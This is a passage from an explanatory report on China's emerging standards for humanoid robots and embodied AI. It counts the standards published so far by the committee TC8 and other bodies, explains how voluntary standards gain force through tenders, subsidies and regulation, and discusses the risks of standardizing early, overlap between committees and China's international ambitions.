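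Four years after the sale, the robot's battery lasts just over half as long as it once did, and a newer model works faster. The factory has no common criteria for deciding whether the robot is scrap or used. It classes the robot as scrap, which rules out refurbishing and reselling it. A technician erases the main computer and removes the links to the factory's accounts, but misses a map of the production line stored in a separate controller. No published standard requires an independent check of the erasure.

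The recycler removes the battery and can send it to an existing battery recycling firm. The recycler has no dismantling guide for the rest of the robot, so it shreds the body, including the new wrist joint, which is less than three years old. The rare-earth magnets from the motors end up mixed with steel and aluminium.

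## How much of the system exists, and must companies follow it?

Little of the system exists so far, and no company has a legal duty to follow it. By early December 2026, TC8 had published five standards, against 52 on its February list, and all five are voluntary. Other bodies had published at least 12 standards on humanoids or embodied AI, but most of those projects began before the system did, so they can't be credited to it.

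### The count

| Published standards | Number | Responsible body | Begun before February 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector standards for humanoids, SJ/T 12353 to 12357 | 5 | TC8 | Unclear |
| National standards for humanoids: GB/T 48317 (five parts) and the simulation platform | 6 | National robotics committee, at least for perception | Yes, at least four |
| Guiding documents on embodied AI data, GB/Z 218.1 and GB/Z 220 | 2 | National AI subcommittee | Yes |
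| Sector standards on embodied AI: SJ/T 12250, YD/T 6770, YD/T 6771 and one on data generation systems | 4 | Drafted by the institutes CESI and CAICT | Very probably |

The total of 17 leaves out group standards, such as the one on lifecycle management, because any association can issue them, and the revised standards for harmonic gears, because they apply to many kinds of robot. The true figure may be slightly higher because SESEC earlier listed a sector standard on embodied AI systems as awaiting approval.

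At most five of the 52 standards on the list are TC8's own. SESEC reports the length of the list but not its titles, so some of TC8's five standards may not be on it. There also seems to be no public breakdown of the list by the six parts. The best clue is a report by the trade site Robotics & Automation News that TC8 planned to start with key components, data and models. The November standards fit the first two priorities, but none deals mainly with models.

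Progress towards the 2028 target of at least 100 standards depends on what the ministry decides to count. The total so far is five if it counts only TC8's own standards, 11 if it counts all humanoid standards, and 17 if it also includes those for embodied AI in general. It also depends on whether the GB/T 48317 series counts as one standard or five. Starting from 11, China would need to publish 89 more in the 25 months to the end of 2028, or between three and four a month. It has published 11 in the nine months since February, so the pace would have to triple. The pace will probably rise, because many drafts are already in progress.

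Some reports make the collection sound more official than it is. *标准赋能向新而行具身智能领域国家标准发布* (浙江省质量科学研究院, September 2026) describes GB/Z 218.1 as one of the first national standards on embodied AI, although it is a guiding document for reference only. *具身智能标准落地 数据质量成新胜负手* (中财网, 2026) calls the dataset standard YD/T 6771 "national-level", but the letters YD/T mark a voluntary sector standard.

The 17 documents also cover the system unevenly. Seven deal with training data or the places where robots train, and none deals mainly with safety or a particular workplace. The sector standards that MIIT proposed in June, including those for substations and appliance factories, would help. 周 also reports a proposed specification for after-sales service, which could begin to fill the gap in maintenance.

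### How a voluntary standard can bind

Suppose a hospital invites bids for a humanoid and asks for at least L3 in collaboration and interaction under the grading standard SJ/T 12355. A maker that ignores the standard breaks no law, but it can't win the contract. If a maker wins by promising L3 but delivers an L1 robot, the hospital can refuse to pay.

In *立标尺 开场景，人形机器人迈向“可验收”阶段*, a commentary for the news site Guangming Online, 肖 (2026) expects buyers to stop asking what tricks a robot can do and start asking which level it has reached on which dimension, and whether it can pass an acceptance test. 肖 gives no example of a buyer who has done so. No public tender for humanoids appears to cite the November standards yet, which isn't surprising after three weeks.

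The closest real cases involve other rules or other robots.

| Route | How it creates pressure | Closest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or tender | The buyer makes compliance a condition | The June template for workplace trials sets its own accuracy and success targets |
| Public money | An agency pays only for tested products | Beijing's subsidy for first uses of new robots |
| Certification | A buyer or insurer asks for a certificate | A chemical plant began using a four-legged robot after CAICT certified it |
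| Citation in a regulation | A binding rule requires a voluntary standard | The November draft measures on robot identification codes |

The Beijing subsidy shows how funding conditions can make testing hard to avoid. *机器人创新产品首试首用奖励申报说明*, the city's instructions for applicants, offers up to 500,000 yuan for a new robot and up to 1 million for a complete application, capped at 2 million per company each year. Humanoids are eligible, but the maker must submit a report from an accredited outside laboratory covering every indicator in the city's product catalogue. Because the catalogue sets the indicators, a robot can probably qualify without a grade under SJ/T 12355, though the city could easily start requiring one.

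A standard binds companies most strongly when a regulation cites it, because a company can turn down a contract or a subsidy but can't opt out of a regulation. The measures on identification codes were still a draft in early December.

Testing is the weakest part of all four routes, because work on the national test methods for humanoids began only in August. Two laboratories could therefore give the hospital's robot different grades, and a losing bidder would have good grounds to complain. A buyer who wants to use the grades now should also specify the test in the contract.

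### Why companies adopt standards, according to TC8

Yin Chengxin of the TC8 secretariat told Yang that companies willingly follow standards that solve a real problem, are practical to apply and make work more efficient. TC8 therefore plans to use surveys, meetings and technical trials to find out what companies need before it drafts standards.

Once standards are published, TC8 plans to tailor training to company size. Large companies would learn how standards can lead innovation, while small ones would get the text with worked examples. TC8 also wants to develop toolkits, such as management software and test templates, that turn clauses into specific tasks. Companies would report difficulties through a feedback platform, and TC8 would regularly assess them and revise the standards faster. Model companies would show their suppliers and customers how to comply.

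The toolkits could matter most. SJ/T 12354, for example, covers training data from collection to destruction. A large robot maker can assign a team to work out what this requires, but a start-up with 20 employees would benefit from a ready-made form for noting who made each recording, who received it and which models were trained on it. In August the toolkits were still only planned, and in November 中金在线 again listed training, implementation and an assessment of results as next steps.

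Yin's three conditions don't address a problem with shared formats. A company that relabels its data to match a standard pays for the work immediately but gains little until its partners use the same labels. Companies might therefore all wait for someone else to go first, even if the standard would make everyone better off. Training doesn't solve this, but a large customer or a subsidy that rewards early adopters could.

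### The case against standardizing early

Yin said that traditional industries take years to upgrade their technology, whereas humanoids change monthly and often weekly. A standard based on 2026 robots could favour their designs and the companies that make them.

SJ/T 12356, for instance, covers electrically driven joints. Suppose a start-up builds a leg that moves with artificial muscles, and its robot walks better and uses less power. If a state-owned buyer requires every joint to comply with SJ/T 12356, the start-up can't bid. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the drafters described the joints that existed and the buyer wanted a simple way to check quality.

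Large companies also do much of the drafting of standards. e-works's *国内首个人形机器人数据集质量评价标准立项* reports that UBTech has led work on eight national and sector standards for humanoids. The robot maker Dobot (Yuejiang in Chinese) helped draft two of the six national standards.

Huawei Cloud co-led the two guiding documents on data. One of them, GB/Z 220, sets requirements for platforms that generate training data, and Huawei sells such a platform, CloudRobo. A promotional article, *具身智能有了国家标准*, presents CloudRobo as the technical foundation of the standards to which Huawei contributed. A rival with a differently built platform would have reason to check whether GB/Z 220 describes what any good platform needs or what Huawei's already does, although advertising tends to exaggerate and more than 50 organisations took part in the drafting. Huawei is also helping to lead a national standard on how robots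 communicate with the cloud, where the choice of protocol could have a larger effect.

Even neutral rules cost small companies more per robot. If testing one model cost 500,000 yuan, a maker that sold 5,000 robots would pay 100 yuan per robot, and one that sold 50 would pay 10,000. According to eWeek's *China Proposes 100+ Humanoid Robot Standards by 2028* (2026), the standards could raise makers' compliance costs but would make robots easier for buyers to compare. humanoid.guide's *China Unveils National Humanoid Robot Standard System* reports that market participants expect standards to favour platforms that consistently meet performance and safety benchmarks. Whether that is good or bad for buyers depends on whether the benchmarks measure useful work or resemblance to existing products.

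There is little independent criticism of the system. Most published comment comes from officials, companies that help draft the standards, and the trade press. Hu Yanping, the Shanghai professor who sees the competing grading scales as a contest for influence, is one of the few outside commentators.

### TC8's reply

TC8's approach is to write standards while companies are developing the robots. In the process Yin described, research for a standard takes place while companies build prototypes and train models, and they apply the finished standard when mass production starts. Robotics & Automation News reports that the goal is to complete each standard within six months. The August draft guideline also includes dynamic updating among its principles.

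E Lei of the Beijing humanoid centre defends the figures in the six national standards as minimums, and told Beijing Daily that the drafters settled on them after repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and users. Older industries usually began mass production before they had standards, but the authorities wanted to give this one guidance early. For decision and planning, the drafters had no comparable foreign standard to adopt.

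Faster drafting would help, because the national series will take effect about two years after its approval as a project, and a robot that was new at the start could be obsolete by then. TC8's first five standards came out eight and a half months after the February release. That is much faster than the national series, but it misses the six-month goal unless drafting started after February.

Standards that are drafted quickly can still be slow to revise. The two standards for harmonic gears went more than three decades without a major update. China's Standardization Law calls for a review generally within five years, which is long enough for several generations of humanoids to appear. TC8's promise of shorter cycles remains untested because its oldest sector standard is less than a month old.

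Drafting standards alongside development also favors established companies, which are mostly the ones with prototypes to study and engineers to spare. A start-up with an unusual design may have neither, and the standard will already be published by the time its robot works. TC8 could reduce this disadvantage by publishing the reasons for each requirement and letting a maker show that a different design achieves the same result.

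E Lei's argument about floors is convincing for performance. A rule that a hand must pick up 90% of rigid objects allows any hand that can do it, including one nobody has invented yet. But an interface standard excludes any connector that doesn't fit, even a better one. Revising the standard often doesn't solve this, because a part maker that has to change its bolts and plugs every year gains little from a common interface.

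TC8 would therefore do well to publish terms and tests early and revise pass marks often, but limit interfaces to the few connections that makers already agree on and leave those unchanged for years. Companies can ignore a bad voluntary standard, but doing so gets harder each time a tender or regulation cites it.

### Which committee writes which rules

TC8 shares the field with at least four national committees.

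| Committee | General role | Work on humanoids or embodied AI |
|---|---|---|
| TC8 | Sector standards for this industry | The five November standards |
| National robotics committee | National standards for robots | Perception and identification codes |
| AI subcommittee, SAC/TC28/SC42 | National standards for AI | Data quality, large models, grading and trustworthiness |
| Data committee, SAC/TC609 | National standards for data | Early research on the sources and elements of embodied AI datasets |
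| Cybersecurity committee, SAC/TC260 | National standards for cybersecurity | A research report on industrial embodied AI |

The division is hard for a company to follow in practice because as many as six documents could apply to one set of recordings. If a firm records a humanoid picking up cups and wants to sell the data, SJ/T 12250 covers how it collects the recordings and SJ/T 12354 covers how it manages them. GB/Z 218.1 and YD/T 6771 both cover their quality. The data committee may add a document on what a dataset should contain, and Gasgoo reports that a national standard on humanoid datasets for whole-body operation is open for comment.

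The standards may fit together well, but if one quality standard allowed 1% of camera frames to be missing and another allowed none, a dataset missing 0.5% would pass the first and fail the second. A firm supplying that dataset would have to meet the stricter rule or ask each customer which one applies.

Overlap was likely from the start. The ministry's 2024 proposal to set up TC8 limited it to sector standards and listed its most urgent subjects as perception and decision-making, operating ability, interfaces for core components, and simulation and testing. Most of these subjects were covered by the six national standards instead. The legal rule against duplicating recommended national standards may not prevent overlap with the AI subcommittee's work, because a GB/Z document isn't a recommended standard.

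CESI, the electronics standards institute, is the main link between the committees. Besides its roles in the AI subcommittee and TC8, it runs the secretariats of the data and cybersecurity committees, and it has led or managed 12 projects in the field. These roles should make conflicting drafts easier to spot. SESEC doesn't list the robotics committee among CESI's secretariats, and the clearest conflict so far involves that committee, whose identification code seems to differ from the one TC8 has already given to 28,000 robots. A public table showing which committee owns each subject, and which document applies when two disagree, would help companies more than another standard.

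### International aims and foreign companies

China wants its standards to shape the international ones. Yin told Yang that TC8 would take part in the overall design of global standards for humanoids, lead some international projects and turn good Chinese solutions into international consensus. Chinese companies shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total, and an editorial by Yicai calls for China to use that share to gain more influence over the rules.

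Each country has one vote at ISO, regardless of its market share. Writing the first draft gives a country more influence, because other countries then spend their time amending it. China has this advantage with ISO 26264-1, on humanoid datasets, because the project leader works at a Beijing research institute. Foreign experts can still change the text. The project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Humanoid robot datasets*, and the German institute already has a national group following it.

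The August draft guideline doesn't appear to set a numerical target for international standards. China's 2024 guideline for the whole AI industry, as posted by the commerce ministry (商务部), called for Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards by 2026, along with more than 50 new national and sector standards.

The draft guideline also seeks mutual recognition between Chinese and foreign standards. China could accept a German laboratory's report on a robot's grip, and Germany could accept a Chinese one, so makers would not have to test twice. Both sides would first need to agree that their tests measure the same thing, and China has not finished its own test methods for humanoids. Recognition is therefore likely to come first for narrow subjects, such as joint torque, and much later for safety in homes.

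A foreign maker can sell in China without following any of the 17 documents, as long as it complies with the country's product laws. It has less say over future standards. According to SESEC, all of TC8's company members are Chinese-owned, although China's Foreign Investment Law promises foreign-invested companies an equal part in standard-setting and anyone could comment on the August draft. Language is another obstacle. In its November announcement, MIIT approved 274 sector standards but only one foreign-language edition, on modelling electronics buildings. The group standard on lifecycle management is also meant to guide importers, so a foreign company that wants to follow it would need a Chinese identification code for each robot.

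Chinese grades and test reports could help foreign buyers compare the robots that dominate the market, but they don't replace local law. A European factory would still have to check a Chinese humanoid against European machinery rules, whatever its level under SJ/T 12355.

Chinese interfaces could spread abroad even without ISO. If most of the world's humanoids used a wrist connector based on SJ/T 12357, a German company that makes robot hands would have to offer that connector or lose most of its potential customers. It would then be following a voluntary Chinese standard that it had no part in writing.
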